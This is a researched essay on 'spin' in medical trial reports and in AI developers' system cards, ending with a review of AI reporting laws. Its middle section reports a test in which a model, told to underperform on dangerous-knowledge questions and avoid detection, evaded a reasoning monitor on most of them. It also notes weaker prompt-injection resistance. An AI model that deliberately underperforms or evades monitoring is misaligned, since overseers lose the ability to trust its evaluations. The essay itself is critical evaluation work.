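Some of these verdicts are decisions about how to treat a model, and others are findings about what it can do. Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, a precaution that it can justify without proving that the model is dangerous. It used the same wording for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But it judged that Mythos 5.1 "has" those capabilities, which is a claim about the model and needs stronger evidence. It was more careful about CB-2, where it held its judgment "with some uncertainty".

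The verdict on Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is a comparison with a more capable model and does not by itself describe a level of risk. The reasoning is sound if Anthropic assessed the more capable model correctly, but any mistake in that assessment carries over to the new verdict.

The evidence for Mythos 5.2 is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used the model on research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. These are opinions about what would have happened, so they could overstate the help, but they suggest that the model saved a lot of time.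 However, the reports scored poorly for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

Anthropic evidently gave more weight to the poor feasibility and judgement than to the time saved. That may be right, since CB-2 concerns replacing experts, and a fast assistant with bad judgement can't do that. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each major system card, agrees that the model probably hasn't reached CB-2. But he calls such verdicts "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have changed this one. In a trial, it would be the result for the primary outcome.

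Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. It also sets earlier warning levels, or alert thresholds. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' published documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the company's latest policy, describes the newest addition as a set of "tracked" levels that trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical one. Reporting that a model reached a warning level gives readers more information than stating that it passed.

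### Whether the reports supported their claims in 2025

Until the spring of 2025, the leading developers mostly said that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the blog AI Lab Watch, concluded from their reports that the tests did not support this claim. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), he repeats the criticism for Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-pro. He points out that leading models generally matched or beat people on biology tests and outscored almost all expert virologists on questions about the experts' own specialties.

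This is one person's reading, and a high score on a written test does not show that a model could help someone build a weapon. Epoch AI examined eight developers and argued that a poor score is reassuring but a good one is "highly ambiguous". Still, Stein-Perlman didn't need to show that the models were dangerous, because the developers had claimed that they weren't and ambiguous evidence doesn't establish that.

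Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used a more systematic method in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting checklist that McCaslin helped write. For most tests, two of them independently judged whether the report met each item fully, partly or not at all. All three then settled disagreements and asked the companies for objections.

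OpenAI's report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable items for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. There were seven items that no report met. One of them requires developers to state what result would prove their conclusion wrong. Mowshowitz asked a similar question about Mythos 5.2 a year later.

Reed and colleagues measured how much developers disclosed, not spin. A developer could explain every test properly and still overstate what the results show. The three reports were also among the more detailed of their time. Epoch AI reported that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had apparently published nothing about testing for biological risk.

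### Forms of spin with documented examples

One familiar form of spin is to stress a favourable result and put a worse one where fewer people will see it. Researchers at the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, found this in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes three safety measures that had become worse:

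- In tests by the UK government's AI safety institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research.
- It was less effective at blocking prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads.
- It handled conversations about self-harm less well.

Anthropic reported all three in the card, but CAISS judged that it did so "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that the model's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". That claim was based on Anthropic's own automated assessment, so it can be true even though a different test found a sharp deterioration. A spun abstract can likewise accurately report a secondary outcome while diverting attention from a worse result.

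Simula's summary has a similar weakness. "Seven times" could mean an increase from 1% to 7% or from 10% to 70%, and the summary doesn't give the rates. CAISS also found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 had deteriorated in comparable ways, so it doesn't consider the problem unique to Anthropic.

Developers also treat non-significant results as reassuring. In the Astra card, OpenAI reported that the model generally handled unsafe requests involving images better than its predecessor, then added that its worse score on hate was "not statistically significant". In that sentence, OpenAI gives no interval for the difference and doesn't say whether the improvements were significant. Testing only the unwelcome results for significance makes the overall results look better than they are.

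The Critical verdict on Astra involves a similar error, because OpenAI treats a failure to find dangerous capability as a reason to conclude that the model lacks it. In a test reported elsewhere in the card, researchers told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and avoid detection. A monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions in that test, and there is no sign that it deliberately underperformed on the biology tests. But in its argument for the Critical verdict, OpenAI relies on low scores and doesn't discuss this possibility.

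An easy test can also hide a real change. OpenAI reported in 2025 that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a set of virology questions when asked to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the questions, later tested both models in a harder format that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but the result still misled readers about how much the model had improved.

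A third documented match is comparing a new model with earlier ones when a human baseline would tell readers more. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology and chemistry scores only with those of other Gemini models, which made the new model look like a modest step forward. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had answered a harder version of one test, which favors the model in that comparison, but the overall picture is still quite different from the one Google DeepMind presented.

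This resembles reporting that patients improved during a trial without saying how the comparison group did. It can also conceal gradual change. If each new model were 10% more capable than the last, no single comparison would look alarming, but the eighth would be more than twice as capable as the original. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Mythos 5.2. He thinks this small improvement probably didn't cross the line, but he doubts that the method would show in advance which improvement will.

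### Forms of spin that are only plausible

It is harder to show that a developer moved a threshold to avoid an unwelcome finding. Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old description focused on a model that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one requires a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for novel weapons among the changes to its policy.

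The new wording looks harder to meet. A model that made an expert team much faster, without replacing any of its experts, might have reached the old threshold but wouldn't reach the new one. This difference mattered in June, when Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but did not cross CB-2.

None of this proves that Anthropic changed the wording to get that result. It published the new wording before the Mythos 5 verdict, and the old description was vague enough to need clarifying. Trial researchers sometimes change a primary outcome too, but CONSORT asks them to report and explain the change, and a public registry usually shows when they made it. To tell whether Anthropic clarified the threshold or moved it, outsiders would need to know what the company had already learned about Mythos 5 when it changed the wording.

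OpenAI's change of tests looks less suspicious. It retired two of its earlier Critical tests and explained why. In the first, a label in the computer environment had revealed to some versions of the model that each problem had a single right answer. The second compared the model's designs with software predictions instead of laboratory results. Astra scored 0% on the first, against a limit of 30%, and 11% on the second, against a limit of 90%, so the switch did not change the verdict. The 0% is odd, however, because each problem had one correct candidate among five. If a correct pick was enough to score, guessing would have scored about 20%. A score below chance may reflect how the model approached the task more than what it knew.

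Reassuring adjectives are common in system cards, but it is hard to tell when they amount to spin. In June, Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 5 provided "limited" uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons. In the same summary, it wrote that the model posed "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Alignment risk is the danger that a model will act against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Anthropic deserves credit for mentioning the increase in the same sentence, but readers can't judge how much the risk rose, because "very low" has no number attached and covers both the old level and the new one.

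A system card's summary can be less reassuring than its body. The executive summary of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 card originally described alignment risk as "low", while the body called it "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June 2026.

OpenAI may also have left an important risk out of a summary. The Astra card opens with what OpenAI calls the seven most important safety points about the launch, and none of them mentions biological weapons. Perhaps OpenAI saw little news in this area because it was keeping its existing safeguards for the High level. But SecureBio had tested Astra and recorded the highest scores it had seen on two sets of virology questions. One of Astra's answers was also the first to earn full marks on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, though SecureBio's experts were unsure that the method would work in practice. On two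 other tests, Astra did no better than its predecessor or somewhat worse. A short mention of these mixed results would have been fairer to readers. The seven points do warn that Astra is harder to monitor than the previous model, so OpenAI was not simply hiding bad news.

### The case for the developers

Developers no longer routinely claim that their best models are harmless. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all began to say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected its coming models to pose a higher risk, even when used by people with no scientific background. News coverage can also add exaggeration. The story's summary referred to OpenAI's "highest risk tier", but the tier in question was High, which is below Critical.

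Admitting that a model may be dangerous costs a developer something. It has to pay for safeguards and turn away some legitimate users.

But developers still have an incentive to reassure readers. A developer that accepts its model may be dangerous now has to persuade them that its safeguards work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that "strong" biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Claims like this need as much checking as claims about capability. When Stein-Perlman reviewed the first such claims in 2025, he found decent evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that their filters were robust, almost no information from Google DeepMind, and dubious claims from xAI.

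Other critics think developers exaggerate the danger. An anonymous biologist argues in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* that Anthropic makes strong claims about biological risk based on tests that outsiders can't inspect, and that it's unclear how a multiple-choice exam measures risk. To judge the quality of the company's work, the biologist looked at a biology test that Anthropic had made available, and reported finding several errors within an hour. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes were from mice.

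That public test measures general skill in analysing biological data, so its errors are only indirect evidence about the risk tests. The biologist also admits that some of the criticisms may be mistaken. The post carries an advertisement for Mechanize, a company that makes training material for AI developers, and twice cites the company's essays to support its argument. The objection about evidence is still sound. Epoch AI also concluded that the tests available in mid-2025 were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, although it thought Anthropic was largely right to take precautions.

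*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because the first version had stopped too many harmless ones. This shows that the filter was badly targeted, but not that Anthropic had overstated what the model could do for the few people who might misuse it.

Both sets of critics complain that they can't see the tests. Developers can justify some of this secrecy, because a detailed account of what a model got right could help an attacker. But that doesn't explain every omission. Epoch AI noted that Anthropic had not given the range of possible scores in its 2025 uplift trial, although this information wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

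Secrecy also makes spin harder to establish. A trial usually has a registered primary outcome to check the conclusion against, but a developer rarely publishes a plan in advance that names a main test and explains how to interpret the result. The nearest equivalent is the developer's safety policy, which the developer can rewrite. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model crosses each threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic called catastrophic risk low under that policy even though the model had reached the top of the scale on many of the tests.

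An overall assessment can be more sensible than a pass mark on a test that has become too easy, but outsiders have less to compare it with. None of the audits described here counted spin, and nobody appears to have rated system cards with an established classification such as that of Lazarus and colleagues. System cards therefore have no figure comparable to the median of 60.5% for the abstracts of failed trials. Raters could probably agree that OpenAI dismissed a worse score as non-significant, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether "low" fairly describes a risk that nobody has measured.

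## Which remedies against spin have been tested in medicine?

Researchers have tested remedies for spin that range from a note of advice for authors to forms with no space for a conclusion. The mildest remedies are the easiest to test in randomized trials, and their results have mostly been disappointing. Stronger ones look more promising, but most tests of them measured how complete or understandable a report was, not how much spin it contained. Such tests are also rare. PLOS Blogs' *5 Things We Learned About Journal Peer Review in 2021* (2021) notes that a systematic review of trials on peer review in biomedicine found only three more trials than a search five years earlier.

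### Advising authors and warning readers

The simplest remedy is to ask authors to avoid spin. Mona Ghannad and colleagues tested this at the journal BMJ Open by randomly assigning 184 manuscripts to two groups. Authors in both groups received the peer reviewers' comments, and those in one group also received short instructions on avoiding four types of spin in the abstract's conclusion. The researchers analysed the 108 manuscripts that went through revision. Two raters who didn't know which authors had received the instructions found spin in 57% of the revised conclusions from authors who had received them and 63% of those from authors who hadn't.

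The difference was not significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 24 percentage points less spin to 13 points more. Ghannad and colleagues wrote that "the existence of a large effect can be excluded". That is doubtful, because a drop of 24 points would remove more than a third of the spin, and the journal would only have to send one extra attachment. Another BMJ journal ran a notice about the trial under the headline *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature*, which is also too definite. The trial shows that instructions are not enough, since more than half of the authors who received them still submitted a conclusion with spin.

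Another mild remedy adds a warning without changing the authors' claims. *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (2014) describes a test of this with 30 abstracts whose conclusions favoured a treatment. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question. For each abstract, the researchers wrote one or two sentences, beginning "This review is limited by", about problems such as small samples or the likelihood that unfavourable studies had gone unpublished. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians who had published trials to read one abstract with or without the warning.

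Average confidence in the results was 4.4 out of 10 with the warning and 4.6 without it, a difference of 0.19 points (interval −0.37 to 0.74). The researchers had designed the experiment to detect a difference of one point, which the interval excludes, so this is better evidence of failure than the BMJ Open trial provides.

The result may not apply to other readers. About half the clinicians had worked on a systematic review and probably knew the usual weaknesses already. The warnings were also mild, with a median length of 27 words, and the favourable conclusion immediately followed them. Patients and carers did respond to cautions in the news experiments by Boutron and colleagues, but the researchers had also removed the spin from those stories.

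### Giving reviewers more to check

Journals could instead rely on peer reviewers, who have no stake in the result and can recommend rejection. Reviewers often lack the information to notice that authors have changed a trial's primary outcome. In *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, Jones, Adams and colleagues tested giving reviewers this information. Thirteen medical journals began sending reviewers a sheet with each trial's registered primary outcome and the dates of registration and enrolment, starting at different times in random order. Reviewers did not know they were part of a study.

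The sheet made no clear difference. The published primary outcome matched one that the researchers had clearly registered in advance in 27 of 68 articles with the sheet (40%) and 40 of 105 without it (38%). After adjustment, the match rate was an estimated 6 percentage points lower with the sheet, with a 90% interval from 27 points lower to 15 points higher. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, but reviewers who had the sheet still let many mismatches through.

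Reminding reviewers to look for specific omissions hasn't worked much better. In two other randomized trials, journals emailed reviewers ten items from the CONSORT checklist and asked them to check that authors had reported each one. The share of items adequately reported in the published articles rose by 0.5 percentage points in one trial and 1.5 in the other, and neither confidence interval extended above 7 points. This is partly because a reviewer's request goes through an editor to the author, who may ignore it.

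### Checklists that editors enforce

Editors have more power than reviewers because they can refuse to publish an abstract until the authors fix it. In January 2008, the CONSORT group published a separate checklist for abstracts. Of five leading medical journals, the *Lancet* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* enforced it, either by emailing authors to revise their abstracts or by having assistant editors make the changes. The *BMJ* mentioned it in its instructions to authors but did not enforce it. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* did not mention it.

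In *Effect of editors' implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts* (2012), Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues compared 955 abstracts that these journals published between 2006 and 2009. They counted how many of nine items each abstract included, among them the size of the effect on the primary outcome, harms and funding. Fewer than half of abstracts had included each item in 2006. In the two journals that enforced the checklist, the average rose immediately by 1.5 items. By the end of 2009 it was 5.4, compared with the roughly 3.5 predicted by the earlier trend. The other three journals showed no significant change.

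Hopewell and colleagues also tested the difference directly, which is more reliable than comparing a significant change with a non-significant one. The immediate gain was 1.9 items larger in the journals that enforced the checklist (p = 0.0006). The evidence is still limited because the journals chose their own policies, only two enforced the checklist, and the raters knew which journal each abstract came from. All five journals also have far more staff than most.

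Like *BMJ Open* in the Ghannad trial, the *Lancet* and *Annals* sometimes only sent authors a message when they were revising. Their message may have worked better because an editor can easily see whether an abstract gives the number of patients analysed, and authors have little reason to resist adding it. People can disagree about whether a conclusion is too favourable, and authors may care a great deal about keeping it. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has tested it.

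Even an abstract with all nine items could still end by recommending a treatment that failed on its primary outcome.

More thorough editing may improve conclusions too. In *Changes to Research Article Abstracts Between Submission and Publication*, Kotanidis, Gorey and colleagues followed articles submitted to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, including many that it rejected and other journals later published. Doctors compared the submitted and published abstracts of the randomized trials, without knowing which was which, for substantive changes in the description of the trial's design, primary outcome, harms and conclusion.

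HealthDay's *Peer review editorial process yield improvements in RCT abstracts* reports that 72% of 229 abstracts in five top general journals had improved in at least one of these areas, compared with 48% of 267 in other journals. The gap was widest for conclusions (48% against 27%). But the study did not randomly assign articles to journals, and the doctors judged whether an abstract was better, although a better abstract may not have less spin. The study's authors all work for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so they have an interest in showing that editing helps.

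A research funder can go further than a journal. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American funder, must publish a final report on every project it pays for. Its editors can't reject a report, but they can keep sending it back for revision. According to PLOS Blogs, reviewers and editors found spin in 55 of 64 reports (86%). Authors changed the text of 38 of those reports and justified their wording in 9.

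The improvement did not carry over to journals, where PCORI had no control over the wording. Reviewers' comments could have applied to 44 journal articles from the same projects, and 27 of these (61%) contained the spin that reviewers had criticised. The share was about the same for articles accepted before PCORI sent its comments (63%) and after (58%). Authors can evidently remove spin when a funder insists, but they don't necessarily change how they present the study elsewhere.

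### What CONSORT 2025 covers

The current CONSORT checklist makes it harder for authors to hide a failed primary outcome. For every primary and secondary outcome, they should report the result in each group and the estimated effect, with a measure of its precision such as a confidence interval. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as death, they should give both the absolute and the relative effect. Authors who report that a drug halved a risk should therefore also report that the risk fell, for example, from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. They should also say where readers can find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, explain any important changes made after the trial began, and identify unplanned analyses.

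Hopewell and colleagues say that abstracts should report the primary outcome's result in each group, the estimated effect and its precision, and important harms. In their handbook, they discuss spin by name and tell authors not to report only the secondary outcomes or subgroups that reached statistical significance.

The guidance on conclusions is much looser. Authors following the checklist for abstracts need only give a "general interpretation of the results". Under the main checklist, the interpretation should be consistent with the results and balance benefits and harms, but authors who believe in their treatment will usually think their interpretation already does this. Depending on how strict they are, editors could use this item to demand changes or accept almost any conclusion as meeting it.

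Evidence on earlier versions of CONSORT is encouraging but indirect. In their statement introducing the new checklist, Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. The review found that articles in journals that endorsed CONSORT reported 25 of 27 items more completely than articles in other journals. Hopewell and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove cause and effect, because journals that endorse CONSORT may have better editors or attract more careful authors.

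### What registration does and does not prevent

Checklists work better if readers can see what the researchers planned. In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. Many more researchers then registered their trials. Registration makes it harder to hide that a trial took place, and it lets anyone compare the registered primary outcome with the published one.

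Trial registration helps only if researchers register on time, describe the outcome clearly and expect someone to check. Of the 419 manuscripts that Jones and colleagues examined, 135 described trials registered late and 33 described unregistered trials. Journals published 117 of the trials registered on time, but only 67 of these (57%) had a published primary outcome that matched a clearly registered one. In the rest, the registered outcome was too vague to check or the published outcome was different.

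Registry entries are often vague. If an entry gives the outcome only as "pain", for example, researchers can choose the scale, the date of measurement and the method of analysis after seeing the data. Hopewell and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the full protocol and analysis plan as well.

Even a precise registry entry doesn't control how authors word their conclusions. They can report the registered outcome correctly, admit that it was non-significant, and still describe a "trend" or emphasise a subgroup. Registration makes some forms of spin easier to detect, but an editor or reader still has to look for them.

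### Standard phrases for certainty

Another approach is to agree on the wording in advance. Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of treatments, encourages its authors to use standard phrases based on GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of a body of evidence. Raters grade the certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and raters lower it for flaws in the studies, inconsistent results, evidence that addresses a slightly different question, imprecise estimates or signs that unfavourable studies were not published.

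Each phrase combines the size of the effect with the level of certainty. GRADE guidance published in 2020 recommends wording along these lines, shown here for a painkiller:

| Certainty | If the estimate is an important benefit | If the estimate is too small to matter |
|---|---|---|
| High | The drug reduces pain | The drug results in little to no difference in pain |
| Moderate | The drug probably reduces pain | The drug probably results in little to no difference in pain |
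| Low | The drug may reduce pain | The drug may result in little to no difference in pain |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the drug's effect on pain | Same |

*Authors can also write "a large reduction" or "reduces slightly", depending on the size of the effect.*

Unlike ordinary hedging, the system doesn't let authors choose "may" or "probably" to suit their argument, because the rating determines the word. The phrases also omit statistical significance, so there is no place for a "trend towards significance" and no reason to treat p = 0.06 as a failure.

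The standard phrases can still mislead when a small study estimates little benefit. In the earlier painkiller example, the smallest trial estimated a benefit too small to matter, but it was inconclusive. If raters marked this evidence down two levels for imprecision, the standard sentence would be that the drug "may result in little to no difference in pain". Despite the "may", many readers would take this as mild evidence against the drug, even though the trial didn't rule out a worthwhile benefit. Adding the confidence interval would make that possibility clearer.

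There is some evidence that the phrases help readers as part of a larger redesign. Santesso and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned members of the public in five countries to read a Cochrane lay summary in either the usual format or a new one. The new format combined standard statements about the effect and the certainty with a table of numbers. Among its readers, 53% understood the benefits, the harms and the quality of the evidence, compared with 18% of those who read the usual format. The researchers changed several things at once, so the phrases may have contributed little to the improvement.

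No trial seems to have tested whether standard phrases reduce spin. Cochrane reviewers also summarise other people's studies, under rules that limit the reviewers' financial ties to companies. A company rating the evidence for its own drug could use the standard phrases exactly as prescribed but choose a generous rating.

### Graded claims on American food labels

American experience with food labels suggests that readers may not understand a scale of certainty from words alone. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA could not ban a weakly supported health claim about a dietary supplement if a disclaimer would stop it from misleading people. The FDA responded by allowing "qualified health claims", which let a company state a possible benefit if it adds wording that reflects the strength of the evidence.

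In 2003, the FDA set out four grades of health claims. Grade A claims had significant scientific agreement and needed no qualification. For grade B, companies had to add that the evidence was "not conclusive", and for grade C that it was "limited and not conclusive". A grade D claim began with "very limited and preliminary scientific research suggests" and ended with the FDA's conclusion that there was little evidence for it. The FDA approved grade D wording for a claim that eating tomatoes may reduce the risk of prostate cancer.

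A shopper sees one label, without the other three grades that would make the order obvious. When the FDA researchers Brenda Derby and Alan Levy tested such labels in an experiment published in 2005, people did not reliably tell the grades apart by the wording alone. Adding a picture of a report card with the letter grade helped them rank the claims. But it also made them more certain about a claim marked B than about an ungraded claim with stronger evidence, perhaps because they read B as a good mark.

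Although shoppers differ from doctors, and a sentence on a packet gets less attention than an abstract, writers who follow a strict rule for using "may" and "probably" can't assume that readers know the rule.

### Drug facts boxes

Writers can give readers the numbers instead of choosing better words. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, doctors at Dartmouth Medical School, designed the "drug facts box", a one-page table that shows how many people out of, for example, 100 had each benefit and side effect with the drug and with a placebo or another drug. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2007) proposed it in *The Drug Facts Box* as an answer to misleading drug advertisements.

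In 2009, Schwartz and Woloshin published two randomized trials of the drug facts box among American adults aged 35 to 70. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, 231 people took part in a trial about heartburn drugs and 219 in one about drugs to prevent heart disease. Everyone received printed advertisements for two drugs. One group's advertisements included the conventional "brief summary", the small print that accompanied American drug advertisements, and the other group's had the box instead. Participants then answered questions by mail.

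The effects were far larger than those of any remedy aimed at authors. Dartmouth Medicine reports that 72% of people with the box correctly identified how much the heart drug Concor reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of people without it. Of those without it, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the 63-point difference would be roughly 53 to 73 points.

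The box also affected which drug people said they would choose. One of the heartburn drugs worked much better than the other, and HCPLive quotes the researchers as concluding that most people without the data "made the wrong choice", while most people with it chose correctly. The choice was hypothetical, so it doesn't show what patients would ask their doctors for or what doctors would prescribe.

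The comparison also favored the box. The standard small print dealt mainly with risks and left out how well the drug worked, so people without the box had to guess the drug's benefit from an advertisement. Participants with the box could presumably look up the answer as they filled in the questionnaire. The trials show that ordinary people can use a simple table of results, but not that the table would correct a misleading conclusion printed beside it.

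Someone also has to decide which results go into the box. For an approved drug, a regulator has already reviewed the trials and can insist that the box include the primary outcome. If a company chose the results, it could fill the box with accurate figures for the outcomes that looked best.

### Two laws on summaries for the public

Legislators in Europe and the United States both wanted the public to see trial results, but they made opposite choices about whether to let sponsors describe the results in prose.

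EU Regulation 536/2014, which has applied since January 2022, normally requires the sponsor of a drug trial to submit a lay summary and a technical summary to a public database within a year of the trial's end. An annex lists ten things the lay summary must contain, including why the researchers ran the trial, who took part, which drugs they received, the results, and where to find more information.

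A 2007 US law let the government require narrative summaries of trial results, in technical or plain language, but only if it decided that they could be "included without being misleading or promotional". The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, issued the detailed regulations in *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016). In its overview, NIH (2016) states that the rule "does not require the submission of narrative summaries". According to the trade article *Highlights from final rule on clinical trial results submissions*, NIH preferred results in tables because it thought summaries could lead to biased reporting.

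| | EU lay summary | US registry entry |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Prose that a layperson can understand | Tables |
| Benefits | "Overall results", with no required statistics | Figures by group for each primary and secondary outcome |
| Harms | Adverse reactions and how often they occurred | Serious events, other events above a 5% threshold, and deaths from any cause |
| Interpretation | "Comments on the outcome" | None required |
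| Planned methods | Main objectives | Full protocol and statistical analysis plan |

The European list leaves a lot of room for spin. Sponsors must cover the results but do not have to identify the primary outcome, give an effect size or state how uncertain it is. The heading for comments also encourages interpretation. European guidance tells sponsors to avoid promotional language, but this is another instruction to authors, and instructions had little visible effect at BMJ Open.

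The list is stricter about harms, since it requires the frequencies of adverse reactions. But adverse reactions are only the events that someone suspects the drug caused. In Study 329, doctors' opinions about what caused the events made paroxetine look safer than the comparison with placebo did. A summary of all adverse events in each group would avoid that problem.

American results tables give a sponsor much less scope to slant the results, and the protocol and analysis plan help outsiders spot a changed outcome. But the tables could still hide a common problem in the same way as the 2001 paroxetine paper on Study 329, because their 5% threshold for reporting non-serious events is similar to the paper's. Serious events have no such threshold, which limits what the tables can hide.

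The greater drawback of the American approach is that few patients can interpret a table of hazard ratios. They will probably rely on an explanation from another source, such as a journalist, a company or now a language model, any of which may introduce spin. The drug facts box suggests that regulators could avoid both spun prose and unreadable tables by requiring a short table designed for the public. No study appears to have compared what patients come to believe under the European and American approaches.

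Both laws also apply only to what sponsors submit to the official database. InterMune made its claims about Actimmune in a press release, and a company today could submit an accurate table to the database and still issue a similar release.

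## What wording could a rule require in AI risk summaries?

California, New York and the European Union all have rules on how AI developers report their risk tests, but as of December 2026 none requires specific wording. A developer could probably comply with all three and still write that a model gives "no meaningful uplift" without stating how large an uplift its test might have missed.

### What the rules ask for

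California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a report whenever they release a new model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. A system card that includes this information meets the requirement.

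The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. One route to such an incident is "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes information that people can find in much the same form without an AI model. This exclusion is close to the idea of uplift, but the law doesn't set a threshold for uplift. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and describes them in a published safety framework.

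In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law does little to standardise the summaries. It sets no minimum level of detail and only encourages developers to follow the industry's best practice. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the level of detail in developers' frameworks among the choices California faces.

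SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover spin even where every number is correct. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception makes motive relevant, although researchers left it out of the medical definition of spin because outsiders can rarely establish it. A developer that honestly misread a non-significant result would have a defence if a court also found the mistake reasonable.

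Lawmakers added the exception when they amended the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A California Legislature analysis shows that the amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

New York could be the easiest place to introduce required wording, although nobody has tested whether its financial regulator's rulemaking power extends that far. The state's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the Act's transparency reports as identical to California's. The Act also creates an oversight office in the financial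 regulator that can adopt rules to implement the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this rulemaking power broad.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. For each of their most capable models, developers that sign the code send the European Commission's AI Office a report justifying why the risks are acceptable. They must also describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which is a useful check on an overconfident conclusion. The public may see much less, because signatories need only publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code lists what the report must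 cover but doesn't prescribe specific wording.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is a much larger penalty than California's. One ground for a fine is giving misleading information in response to a Commission request, but that wouldn't cover a reassuring sentence addressed to the public.

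### Complaints about misleading statements

No regulator appears to have penalised a developer for a misleading summary of a risk test. The first public allegation under SB 53 was that OpenAI had not followed its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required for models with High cybersecurity risk.

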